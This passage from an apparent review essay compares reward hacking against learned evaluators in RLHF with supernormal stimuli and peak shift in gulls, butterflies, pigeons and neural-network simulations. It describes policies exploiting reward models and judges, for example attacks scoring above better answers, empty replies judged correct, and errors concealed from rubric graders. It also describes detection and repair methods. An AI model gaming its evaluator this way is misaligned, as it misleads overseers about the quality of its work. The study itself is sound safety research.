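New human labels can correct an error that every evaluator shares, if people notice the error. Wolf and colleagues found that four rounds of relabelling reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. More recent methods update the evaluator continuously. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes one in which the policy generates a group of answers at each training step, and the reward model learns from them before scoring the policy again. This keeps the reward model's training data close to the policy's current outputs, but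 it adds no new human judgement. In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can develop the same blind spots.

Bukharin and colleagues instead repaired reward models before training the policy, using their search for answers on which two evaluators disagree. Their attacking policy earned the reward R₁ − λR₂ only if R₁, the score from the evaluator under attack, was above that evaluator's average for ordinary answers to the prompt. R₂ is the score from another evaluator, and λ is greater than 1.

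Researchers attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored its answer above one that people judged better. This happened in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, compared with 18–24% for answers from ordinary overoptimized policies. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. Exploits found for one reward model rarely worked on another.

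To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of these answers with ordinary good ones, labelled the ordinary ones as preferred, and retrained the model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the repaired model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps, but their best result was only slightly better.

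The whole process took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 exploits made the policies worse, probably because the exploits were too similar. The search also misses any answer that both evaluators overrate. This gap is serious because ordinary overoptimized policies mostly produced good answers with quirks, such as too much formatting, that multiple evaluators often overrate.

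### Penalties written during training

A language model can also look for exploits while the policy is learning. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested this on counselling replies and short stories. Every five training steps, a language model read 32 recent answers and their scores. It looked for recurring faults that the reward model seemed to favour and could add one written penalty at a time. A smaller model then checked every new answer and subtracted half a point for each penalty that applied. Penalties that no longer applied to any answer were dropped.

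Outside benchmarks measured quality during 200 steps of training. "End" is the average over the last 50 steps.

| Training | Counselling, peak | Counselling, end | Stories, peak | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Training on the reward model alone gave a higher reward-model score than training with penalties in both tasks, but lower quality. The penalties raised peak quality and reduced the later decline. Stopping the run without penalties at its peak would remove much of the final difference in quality. In counselling, this would recover 0.30 of the 0.45 points. Developers would need a trustworthy benchmark to identify the peak.

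Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic". With penalties, "Okay" spread just as quickly until a penalty explicitly covered it, because the method can only respond to habits that have already appeared. A penalty may also push the policy towards a different habit, as the length penalties did, but here the language model can then write another penalty.

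Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered. Policies still found ways to exploit the retrained model, and adding penalties still improved the results. So even though Bukharin and colleagues stopped one kind of attack, a repaired evaluator may not withstand long training.

### Evaluators that reason or follow a rubric

Some developers replace the reward model with a language model that reasons before judging, or that checks each answer against a written list of criteria (a rubric). In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, reasoning made the judges more accurate on ordinary stories, but the policies trained with those judges usually ended up worse. The judge in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* accepted empty replies as correct. Neither result suggests that more elaborate judging is enough to prevent exploitation.

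A rubric lists the grading criteria, so a developer can see why an answer scored well. But as Baldo and colleagues point out, it rewards only what its writers thought to include. For example, a false summary can satisfy a rubric that requires only the main event, a date and fewer than 50 words. Good criteria are also hard to apply consistently. Baldo and colleagues cite a finding that psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating chatbot replies, even with a shared rubric and training.

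Wang and colleagues list rubric graders among the evaluators that policies can exploit, by complying selectively and concealing errors. Baldo and colleagues used written criteria only to subtract points from a reward model's score. An incomplete list of criteria does less harm when used this way, because the reward model still scores qualities the list omits.

### How a developer can notice exploitation

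The clearest sign of exploitation is a proxy score that keeps rising while an independent measure falls. A held-out evaluator, which is not used to train the policy, can provide that measure, but it should have learned from different data than the proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated their policies with a large reward model trained on the same comparisons as their reward model ensembles. They found more overoptimization when they used a language model that had not seen those comparisons. Reward models from the same pretraining run also overrated the answers that the others scored highest.

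Growing disagreement among evaluators is another warning sign of exploitation. In the same experiments, reward models agreed less about how to rank a policy's summaries as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Agreement is less informative because evaluators can share errors.

People can check samples of answers, ideally without knowing which come from the new policy. Random samples often miss rare exploits. If one answer in 1,000 is an exploit, as in the last row of the heavy-tail table, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one. A reader of the online post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* noted that such answers should stand out because of their extreme scores, so reviewers should also read the highest-scoring answers. Reading those answers doesn't help with common habits that raise every score a little, or with errors that reviewers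 find convincing.

Counting makes common habits easier to find. A developer can track average length, the share of answers with lists, the most frequent opening words and how similar answers to different prompts are. Developers need to compare these results with those for the starting policy and for the answers people preferred. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data, lists were no more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, so a rise in their use from 8% to 50% could not have reflected what people chose. Baldo and colleagues also found repeated patterns in the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model did not score, so counting words there is worthwhile.

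A language model can describe habits that simple counts miss, such as stacking several questions in one reply, but it reads far fewer answers than word counts can cover. A habit found in 1% of answers would appear at least twice in a random sample of 32 only about 4% of the time. Word counts can include every word in every answer the policy writes during training, so nobody has to suspect "goblin" or "galactic" in advance.

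## Animals that prefer exaggerated imitations

Biologists have long tested animals by changing one feature of an egg, a beak or a mate and counting the responses, much as Zhang and colleagues tested evaluators for a bias towards lists and bold text. Some animals respond more to an exaggerated imitation than to the real thing. But when researchers tried several degrees of exaggeration, the response often levelled off or fell, and some exaggerations had no effect.

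### A red rod and a gull's beak

An adult herring gull has a yellow beak with a red spot near the tip. Newly hatched chicks peck at the spot, and the parent regurgitates food for them. The biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed chicks a series of model heads. In 1950 they reported that chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its tip, even though it hardly resembled a head.

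Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. Ross-Smith (2009) repeated the comparison with a closely related species in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. The chicks in the main experiments hatched in an incubator, so they had never seen a parent. In the first experiment, 31 chicks pecked an average of 21.7 times in 30 seconds at a rod 3 mm thick and 17.1 times at a card model of a normal head, whose beak was 16.5 mm deep. They pecked an average of 16.2 times at a model of the beak seen from below, the view that Tinbergen and Perdeck thought might explain the rod's appeal.

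Two further experiments, each with 22 chicks, gave the normal head only some of the rod's four features. One added a single feature, and the other added three.

| One feature added | Pecks in 30 seconds | One feature left out | Pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal head | 10.4 | Normal head | 20.1 |
| Extra length | 11.1 | Extra length | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | Thinness | 22.3 |
| Red beak | 13.9 | Red beak | 17.6 |
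| White stripes | 17.1 | White stripes | 14.1 |
| Rod | 20.9 | Rod | 22.0 |

The stripes mattered most and the red colour probably came second. Doubling the beak's length or making it as thin as the rod had almost no effect. In the first of these experiments, the separate gains from the four features add up to 10.9 pecks, close to the rod's lead of 10.5.

The second experiment is less favourable to the classic result. A long, thin, red beak without stripes received fewer pecks than a normal head, and the rod's lead over the normal head was not significant. Ross-Smith suggests that a series of very attractive models had made the chicks peck more in general. The rod received 21 or 22 pecks in each of the three experiments, while the same kind of normal head received 10 to 20, so the rod's advantage ranged from 9% to 101%.

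Adult gulls of this group have no white stripes on their beaks, so the rod's most effective feature doesn't exaggerate anything a chick would see on its parent. In the terms used earlier for high-scoring text, the rod is a mixed case. Its all-red colour exaggerates the red spot on the parent's beak, but the appeal of its stripes comes from something else, possibly their resemblance to the ringed worms that young chicks eat.

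The response increased only up to a point. Ross-Smith tested seven thicknesses of rod on 54 chicks taken from nests. Pecking rose from 13.3 at 1 mm to 18.6 at 3 mm and 4.5 mm, then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm. Chicks preferred 2 mm stripes to 1 mm stripes, but when the rod had three stripes, most preferred 3 mm stripes to 6 mm ones. A fully striped rod had no consistent advantage over one with three stripes.

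### Tinbergen's corrected data

Another of Tinbergen's experiments tested the colour of the spot, and textbooks often cite it as proof that chicks prefer red. In the original data, published in 1948, chicks pecked more at a model with a black spot than at one with a red spot. Tinbergen blamed the method, because the red-spotted model had appeared more often than any other and the chicks might have lost interest in it. He later adjusted the figures, and eventually described an experiment he had never carried out, in which every model appeared equally often.

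Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden University, traced these changes through Tinbergen's publications. According to the abstract of ten Cate's essay, reproduced in Machteld (2013), the accounts became increasingly detached from the data, with large discrepancies in when and how the experiment was done and what it found.

ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, then ran both versions using replicas of the original models. When they showed the red-spotted model more often than the others, red again failed to come first. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first and the order of the other models stayed the same. Interest in the red model had also fallen disproportionately in the first version, as Tinbergen had supposed.

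The replication supported Tinbergen's conclusion that chicks prefer red, although his original data hadn't. But red is the natural colour of the spot, so this result shows only that chicks prefer the normal colour to others. The replication did not include the thin rod. The best evidence that chicks prefer something else to a normal head comes from Ross-Smith's experiments on a different species, where the strength of the preference varied widely.

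### Oversized eggs

A herring gull that finds an egg just outside its nest will usually roll it back in. Gerard Baerends, a former student of Tinbergen's, used this habit to find out which eggs gulls prefer. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he and his students took about 200 fake eggs to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Baerends and Drent published the results in 1982 in the second part of the monograph *The Herring Gull and its Egg*, which Delius (1984) summarizes in a review.

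The dummy eggs ranged from half to twice the length of a normal egg. At twice the length, an egg of the same shape has eight times the volume. Gulls were more likely to retrieve larger dummies across this range. They also showed a weaker preference for eggs of normal size, which Baerends and his colleagues attributed to fear of the largest dummies. The gulls therefore had two opposing responses to size, and the experiments don't show which would be stronger for eggs more than twice the normal length.

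Dummies with exaggerated shapes, longer or broader for their size than a normal egg, did slightly worse. Cylinders and prisms did even worse, though gulls would still retrieve and incubate them.

Gulls preferred green eggs to brown ones, although brown is close to the most common colour of their own eggs. Yellow, blue and red followed in that order. The least popular colours could make a gull stop incubating. Adults ranked red last when choosing eggs, even though chicks of the same species peck at it. The review reports these preferences as clear, but according to the university's account, gulls don't care about colour. Gulls also preferred dark speckles on a light background, and more and smaller speckles.

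The effects of size, shape, colour and speckling roughly added together. A green dummy 50% larger than a normal egg, with dense, dark speckles, was clearly more attractive than a real egg. Copies without exaggerated features were less attractive than real eggs, for reasons the monograph doesn't adequately explain, so the exaggeration evidently made up for whatever the copies lacked.

These results call for some caution because the researchers chose each comparison based on the result of the previous one. Delius thought this procedure involved a good deal of arbitrary choice and would be hard to repeat. Experience also changed the results, since gulls that had incubated an unusual dummy egg often came to prefer it.

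A more famous example is the oystercatcher, a black and white shorebird. Tinbergen's 1951 book *The Study of Instinct* describes one trying to brood a giant egg in preference to its own. The description doesn't include counts or a series of egg sizes, so it can't show how common the preference is or at what egg size it stops. The gull experiments are much better evidence on both points.

### Butterflies that chase a faster flutter

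The male silver-washed fritillary, an orange woodland butterfly, finds females by sight and flies after them. Dietrich Magnus ran a long series of experiments on what attracts the males. He published them in German in 1958, and *Butterflies as Signal Receivers* (Freeman, 1998) summarizes them. Magnus moved paper models through the air on a rotating arm and recorded which ones wild males approached.

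Males preferred larger models to smaller ones and strong orange to paler shades. The model's shape made no difference. Removing a female's black markings had no significant effect, but making them coarser and denser made the model less attractive.

A butterfly of this size beats its wings about ten times a second, but most strikingly, males always preferred the faster-fluttering of two models, up to the machine's limit of 40 cycles a second. Magnus then built a device, often described as a rotating drum, that spun a model on its axis. Males were more attracted to the model the faster it spun, up to 50 turns a second, and ignored it above that speed. Magnus assumed the flicker had become too fast for them to see, so the model looked like a steady blur.

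This is the clearest case of a response that keeps rising far beyond the natural range, though it ends abruptly at a limit probably set by the butterfly's eye. Other insects can be more selective. *How flies are flirting on the fly* describes an experiment in which male green bottle flies chose between a steady light and a pulsing one that imitated sunlight flashing off a female's wings. They preferred the pulsing light when it flashed 178 or 250 times a second, but showed no marked preference for it at 110 or 290.

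Attracting a male is also only the first step towards mating. Male fritillaries are a brighter orange than females, so Freeman pinned a dead male and a dead female 50 cm apart in an English wood and watched whether passing males approached the male or the female.

| Pinned specimen | Approaches | Landings | Share of approaches that led to a landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 24 | 4 | 17% |
| Female | 8 | 6 | 75% |

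The brighter colour drew three times as many approaches, but males usually left without landing. At close range they can probably detect the female's scent, as Magnus had found. A strong visual signal can therefore bring a male to the wrong target without making him try to mate. Freeman's painted paper models attracted no males, probably because the watercolour was too pale.

### Beetles on beer bottles

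In September 1981, the entomologists Gwynne and Rentz noticed male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles near Dongara in Western Australia. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), they suggested that the bottles' brown colour and the light reflected from small bumps in the glass attracted the males. Females are also brown, and small pits in their wing cases reflect light in a similar pattern.

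The bottles were several times as long as the beetles. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* gives the beetle's length as about 4 cm, while the bottles held 375 ml. Males normally fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females.

Gwynne and Rentz then ran an experiment with four bottles placed side by side on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes their count of six males, none of which left until the researchers removed them. One male stayed on a bottle while ants bit its genitals. Rentz recalls in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* that ants dragged beetles off the bottles and that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles.

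The observation shows that the mistake can be harmful and that the males did not correct it. It is weaker evidence of a preference for exaggeration. The test with four bottles did not give the males a choice between bottles and females, and it did not vary size, colour or texture separately. The bottles may simply have looked enough like females to trigger mating. Without a range of sizes, the test also cannot show whether a larger bottle would have attracted more beetles or fewer.

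### The cuckoo chick's begging call

People made the imitations in all these cases, but some animals also exploit exaggerated signals. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and its chick pushes out the host's eggs and young. Reed warblers then feed this one chick about as much as they would feed four of their own.

In an experiment published in 1998, Davies, Kilner and Noble tested what makes reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick as much as they do. They put a lone blackbird or song thrush chick, about the size of a cuckoo chick, in a reed warbler's nest. The warblers brought it less food than they brought a cuckoo chick, so size alone couldn't explain the feeding. When a loudspeaker next to a blackbird chick played a cuckoo chick's begging calls, the warblers brought as much food as they did for a cuckoo chick. Recordings of a whole brood of reed warbler chicks had the same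 effect.

A cuckoo chick calls so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood. The call is exaggerated for a single chick, but it resembles the sound of a full brood, and the host parents respond at about the level they would to one. In that respect, the call is closer to a copy of a natural signal than to an exaggerated one, such as an egg larger than any gull could lay. Noble and colleagues found in 1999 that the cuckoo chick's bright red mouth was not a supernormal stimulus for three common hosts, although it looks like an exaggerated signal.

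Hosts that raise a cuckoo usually lose their whole brood, so natural selection favours hosts that avoid raising one. Most known defences act before the chick hatches. Reed warblers, for example, reject some eggs that look different from their own, and cuckoos have in turn evolved eggs that match their hosts' more closely.

Defences against cuckoo chicks are rarer. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner reported in 2003 that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandoned about 40% of nests with a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick and all the nests with a shining bronze-cuckoo chick. The Horsfield's chick sounds much more like a fairy-wren chick when it begs than the shining bronze-cuckoo chick does. Some gerygones, another group of small songbirds, drag cuckoo chicks out of the nest.

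Reed warblers reject cuckoo eggs but go on feeding a cuckoo chick that grows much larger than they are. In 1993, Arnon Lotem proposed that the risks of learning could explain the difference. If a bird learned what its chicks look like from its first brood, and its first chick was a cuckoo, it would reject its own young in every later year. The risk is smaller with eggs because the host usually sees some of its own alongside the cuckoo's. Accepting every chick can therefore be the better rule, even though cuckoos exploit it.

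### Claims about people

Popular books, such as Deirdre Barrett's *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), apply the idea to junk food and pornography. There is good evidence that people overeat some processed foods. In a controlled trial published in 2019, 20 adults ate about 500 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet than on a minimally processed one, but the trial didn't test whether exaggerated sweetness, fat or salt was the cause. The claim about pornography is based mostly on analogy with animals, and there is little direct evidence for it.

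## Why animals and trained networks both respond to exaggeration

Two explanations of supernormal stimuli also apply, at least in outline, to learned evaluators. The first is that natural selection can't correct an animal's response to things it never meets. The second is that an animal that learns to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one often responds most to a stimulus that differs even more from the unrewarded one than the rewarded one does. Biologists have also trained small neural networks as stand-ins for animals, with disputed results.

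An animal that responds to a signal is called a receiver. The comparison matches receivers with evaluators like this:

| In animals | In learned evaluators |
|---|---|
| Receiver, such as a gull with an egg outside its nest | Evaluator |
| Stimulus | Output, such as an answer or a picture |
| Strength of the response | Score |
| Stimuli that the animal or its ancestors met | Outputs that people compared or rated |
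| Natural selection or individual learning | Training on human judgements |
| Experimenter or animal that produces an exaggerated signal | Policy or search that raises the score |

### Nothing corrects responses to stimuli that never occur

Natural selection can act against a wrong response to a stimulus only if animals encounter that stimulus. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, used this to explain why some preferences rise beyond the natural range. Suppose gulls sometimes retrieve pebbles smaller than their eggs. Gulls that respond more to larger objects will save more eggs, so selection favours them. But no gull lays an egg twice the normal length, so preferring one would do a gull no harm.

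An evaluator's training leaves the same gap. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the evaluator's scores only for the answers people compared, which in the answer-length example had 50 to 300 words. Three evaluators could give all of those answers the same scores but give a 1,000-word answer 20, 6 and 0.4 points. They would have the same training loss, although only the third scores the long answer correctly.

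This argument explains why a response can keep rising beyond the familiar range, but it would also allow the response to level off or fall. Gulls retrieved larger dummy eggs more readily but responded slightly less to exaggerated shapes, which are also absent from nature. Some other factor must determine which way the response changes outside the familiar range.

If the argument is right, adding the missing penalties should help. Developers can do this by collecting new judgements of a policy's latest outputs, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of gulls with giant eggs in the colony. Such relabelling reduced overoptimization in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. Penalties aren't always enough, though, since reed warblers still feed cuckoo chicks.

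### Hanson's pigeons

Peak shift gives the response to exaggeration a direction. In 1959, the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons with food for pecking at a disc lit with yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres (nm). Four groups also learned that a second wavelength brought no food, either 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm depending on the group. A control group trained without a second wavelength.

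Hanson then tested the birds on a range of wavelengths without giving them food. The control group pecked most at 550 nm. The birds that had learned to ignore 555 nm pecked most at about 540 nm, a colour for which they had never been rewarded. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, point out that the peak moved further from 550 nm when the unrewarded wavelength was closer to 550 nm.

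The response at the new peak can be much stronger than the response to the rewarded stimulus. Weiss and Weissman (1992), in *Generalization Peak Shift for Autoshaped and Operant Key Pecks*, trained pigeons to distinguish 528 nm from 540 nm light. Some had to peck to get food, while others pecked at the light even though pecking did not affect the food. All the birds pecked most at a wavelength beyond the rewarded one. In the second group, peak rates were 33% to 80% higher than the rates at the training stimuli, according to the abstract reproduced in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*.

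Other peak shifts are weaker. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* describes experiments in which bumblebees visited the rewarded stimulus about as often as a new one farther from the unrewarded stimulus, so the response curve had a flat top rather than a higher peak. The unrewarded stimulus was three steps from the rewarded one in a series of six, and Hanson's results suggest that this distance would produce only a small shift.

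An unrewarded stimulus shifts the peak response only if it is similar to the rewarded one. Ghirlanda and Enquist cite the example of pigeons that learned to respond to a 1,000-hertz tone but not to silence. The pigeons responded most at 1,000 hertz, because silence isn't closer to high tones than to low ones.

### Subtracting one bell curve from another

The psychologist Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937. Reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and fades on either side. Lack of reward creates a tendency not to respond, centred on the unrewarded stimulus. The strength of the response to any stimulus is the first tendency minus the second.

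Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1, and let both tendencies be bell curves of equal height with a width (standard deviation) of 1:

response(x) = exp(−x²/2) − exp(−(x + 1)²/2)

| Stimulus x | Tendency to respond | Tendency not to respond | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 1.00 | −0.39 |
| −0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
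| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The response peaks at about 0.56, near x = 0.54, and is 42% higher there than at the rewarded stimulus. It rises just past x = 0 because the tendency to respond has hardly begun to fall, while the tendency not to respond is falling steeply. Further out, both tendencies are close to zero, and so is the response.

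The peak moves to 0.76 if the unrewarded stimulus is 0.5 away, and to 0.03 if it is 3 away, so the example also reproduces the effect of distance in Hanson's experiment. But with equal curves, the peak can never move more than one width past the rewarded stimulus. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) describes peak shift as a "directional, but limited" preference, which is consistent with this limit.

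Peak shift also seems to occur outside the laboratory. Young zebra finches learn to recognize the sexes from their parents' appearance. Ghirlanda and Enquist cite a 1995 finding that males later preferred females whose beak colour differed from their father's even more than their mother's did.

### Responses that keep rising

Subtracting bell curves can't explain a response that never declines, like that of the fritillaries that preferred faster fluttering up to the machine's top speed. The subtraction bases the response on similarity, and nothing is more similar to the rewarded stimulus than the stimulus itself. Any other stimulus can therefore draw a stronger response only by being less like the unrewarded one.

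Ghirlanda and Enquist replace similarity with overlap. They describe a stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor cell in the eye or ear, on a scale from 0 to 1. To find the overlap of two stimuli, they multiply the two activations of each cell and add up the results. The predicted response to a new stimulus s then depends on:

overlap(s, rewarded) − overlap(s, unrewarded)

In a hypothetical ear with two cells, an unrewarded sound activates both at 0.4, and a louder, rewarded sound activates both at 0.6. The formula gives 0.72 − 0.48 = 0.24 for the rewarded sound and 1.08 − 0.72 = 0.36 for a still louder sound that activates both cells at 0.9. The prediction keeps rising with loudness until the cells can't respond any more strongly.

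If the quieter sound is rewarded, the formula favours ever quieter sounds. Rats behaved this way in a 1975 experiment with noises of 78 and 87 decibels. Whichever noise was rewarded, their responses increased from the unrewarded noise to the rewarded one and kept increasing beyond it.

A change of wavelength, by contrast, activates some cells more and others less, while the total stays about the same. With 50 simulated cells that each respond to a limited range of wavelengths, the overlap formula produced a limited peak shift like the one Hanson found. The formula can also explain a preference for contrast. Ringed plovers preferred dummy eggs with black speckles on white to their own, which have dark brown speckles on light brown. If the sandy nest background acts as the unrewarded stimulus, the most attractive egg differs from it more than a real egg does, with a lighter base and darker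 speckles. The researchers tested no other dummies, so this explanation remains a guess.

Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed studies on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals in *A century of generalization* and found the same two patterns across these groups. Responses often kept rising as a stimulus grew more intense, but peaked near the familiar stimulus when the amount of stimulation stayed constant. These patterns differed little between learned and inherited responses. They found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation.

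### Why pairs of answers could have the same effect

A reward model learns from preferred and rejected answers, much as Hanson's pigeons learned from rewarded and unrewarded lights. For an evaluator that simply adds up weighted features, the correspondence is exact at the start of training. Each comparison changes the weights in proportion to:

(1 − P) × (features of the preferred answer − features of the rejected answer)

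P is the probability that the evaluator currently gives to the person's choice. If all the weights start at zero and are updated only after a full pass over the data, P is ½ for every pair during the first pass, and the first update makes the weights proportional to the average difference between preferred and rejected answers. An answer's score is then proportional to its overlap with the average preferred answer minus its overlap with the average rejected one. This is Ghirlanda and Enquist's formula with features in place of receptor cells.

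Later training passes give more weight to pairs that the evaluator still gets wrong, but the score remains a weighted sum of features. If preferred answers were slightly longer than rejected ones and nothing else differed, the score would keep rising with length. A reward model's last layer also computes a weighted sum, but its features come from a large network that can bend or flatten the relationship between length and score.

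The animal results suggest two predictions. First, an evaluator's score should keep rising with features that an answer can simply have more of, such as words, but should peak a little past the preferred answers for features that involve a trade, such as a casual tone in place of a formal one. Second, the direction of the exaggeration should depend on which answers people rejected. If padded answers usually lose in the training data, the evaluator may give its highest scores to answers that are too short, much as some of the rats favoured the quieter noise. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one, which is consistent with this prediction but has other possible explanations.

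No published experiment seems to have measured peak shift in a reward model. Tests such as those by Zhang and colleagues compare an answer that has a feature with one that doesn't, so they can't show where the score peaks. A direct test would be to train several reward models on the same preferred answers, but vary how far the rejected answers are from them on one scale, such as formality. If peak shift occurs, the highest-scoring answer should lie furthest past the preferred answers when the rejected ones are closest to them.

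### Networks trained to choose a mate

Simulations come closest to such a test. Enquist and Arak (1993), in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, trained networks to act as female birds. Each network had a retina of 6 × 6 cells, a middle layer of 10 cells and one output cell, whose activity meant that the female accepted the male. The males were bird-like patterns of black squares.

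The networks learned to accept a male with a tail two squares long and to reject random patterns and a male of another species, whose tail was one square long. After training, they responded even more strongly to longer tails, which they had never encountered. Enquist and Arak concluded that recognition systems have "inevitable biases in response", and that these biases might be enough to explain the evolution of ornaments such as long tails.

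Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, describes a failed attempt to repeat this, which Kamo, Kubo and Iwasa had published in 1998. They used the same network and images, and a genetic algorithm with these steps:

1. Each of 20 networks responds to 150 images: 50 of the right species, 50 of the wrong species and 50 random patterns.
2. A network gains a point for accepting the right species and loses one for accepting anything else.
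3. The program copies the 10 best networks twice, discards the others and randomly changes about a tenth of the connection weights.

After 10,000 rounds, the networks accepted the right species 98.1% of the time and the wrong one 2.6% of the time. They often accepted tails of three squares, but significantly less often than tails of two. Acceptance also peaked at two squares in tests with fractional lengths, which were made with a grey square at the end of the tail.

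Kamo suspects that Enquist and Arak stopped training too early or used a less efficient selection method, but they didn't describe their procedure well enough to check. The choice of random patterns also mattered. When the patterns had only two black squares, the networks accepted males with extra-long wings nearly as often as the right species, presumably because counting black squares had become a useful shortcut.

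If exaggerated preferences come from incomplete training, the failed replication is only weak evidence that reward models lack them. Kamo's networks had a task with clear right answers and learned it almost perfectly. Reward models learn from people who disagree with one another, so their predictions are much less accurate. Their scores also have no upper limit, whereas a network that already accepts 98% of the right males has almost no room to respond more strongly to anything else. Kamo did find exaggeration in a related model, where signals evolved alongside the networks. The signals became more exaggerated when each generation of networks learned from scratch than when it inherited its weights.

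In *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* (1995), the zoologists Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford argued more broadly that networks with so few units may not work like animals' recognition systems, and that the networks' responses to exaggerated signals may not closely parallel peak shift or supernormal responses. This objection weakens the simulations as evidence about birds. It matters less for learned evaluators, which are trained neural networks, though networks with billions of connections may behave differently from Enquist and Arak's, which had 370.

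### When signals and networks evolve together

In 1994, Enquist and Arak let coloured patterns and networks evolve together. Patterns survived if the networks recognized them, and networks survived if they could tell those patterns from others. This setup is closer to training a policy against an evaluator that also keeps learning. The patterns became symmetrical and brightly coloured, and Enquist and Arak proposed that any system that has to recognize objects from different angles will favour symmetry.

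Bullock and Cliff, in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, repeated the simulation and also got symmetrical patterns. They traced the symmetry to the program's rotation of each pattern by multiples of 90 degrees. When they used 16 orientations instead of four, the patterns became much more uniform in colour. Even patterns that started out with mirror symmetry lost their complex structure. The networks had a bias towards uniformity, and the original symmetry was a by-product of the training set-up.

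The strong colours remained after this change. The dominant colour depended partly on the network's starting weights, and a pattern that began as solid green could end up solid blue. Similarly, HPSv2 tends to produce reddish pictures while PickScore favours purple, although nobody has shown that those two biases have the same cause. The networks had also learned to reject plain black and plain white, which may have pushed the patterns towards the other extreme colours.

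Later networks did better in direct comparisons with animals. Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998), in *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, trained networks on tasks from published animal experiments, and the networks reproduced both peak shift and the effects of intensity. Ghirlanda and Enquist's *How training and testing histories affect generalization* reports that a simple network also reproduced how peak shift changes when an animal learns a discrimination without making errors. These results make it plausible that learning from contrasts favours exaggeration in many kinds of system, but they don't show that it must do so in every network.

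### Which machine habits fit

Length fits this explanation best, because preferred and rejected answers differed only slightly in length, but training gave the reward models a strong preference for longer ones. Answers also grew longer in mathematics training that used no learned evaluator, and that growth needs a different explanation.

Colour saturation and the artistic look of tuned pictures also fit this explanation well, because the score from a weighted sum like the LAION predictor's keeps rising as a picture gains more of whatever distinguished the top-rated pictures. A red or purple tint fits less clearly, because nobody has shown that people preferred a slight tint in the training pictures.

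Playful wording partly fits the pattern of exaggeration. A reward meant to encourage playfulness can make a policy more playful than users enjoy, but that doesn't explain why the policy converged on goblins.

The evidence that peak shift explains the overuse of lists is mixed. People preferred lists in some datasets, but lists also became more common in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, where the preference data contained no contrast favoring them, so peak shift is an unlikely cause there.

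**Flattery** needs neither explanation when users themselves rate it highly, because the evaluator's score then matches their ratings.

Numbers written above turtles don't exaggerate anything people like about turtle pictures, and extra limbs don't exaggerate a feature people like either.

High scores for gibberish fit Staddon's argument but not peak shift. People never rejected such strings during training, so nothing corrected their scores. Peak shift doesn't fit because gibberish doesn't exaggerate any difference between preferred and rejected answers.

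**Near-identical pictures** fall outside both explanations, because maximizing the average score would produce them even with a perfect evaluator.

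## Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Optimizing against a learned evaluator can produce meaningless text, but the experiments on gulls and butterflies produced nothing comparable. Either developers search harder than biologists do, or evaluators have stranger flaws than animals have. Researchers have partly separated these explanations by searching for pictures that excite neurons in monkeys. Animals and evaluators also differ in who is harmed by a mistake, what corrects it, and whether it counts as a mistake because it defeats someone's purpose.

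### How much each search covers

The biologists in these studies tried far fewer candidates than the AI researchers did. Baerends and his students took about 200 dummy eggs to their gull colony, and Ross-Smith tested seven thicknesses of rod. Black retrained an image generator for Clark and colleagues, and 50,000 of its pictures were scored. Gao and colleagues sampled up to 60,000 answers to a prompt. Biologists also tend to start with a feature they suspect matters, such as size or colour, and make versions with more of it, which is partly why the stimuli they find are exaggerations.

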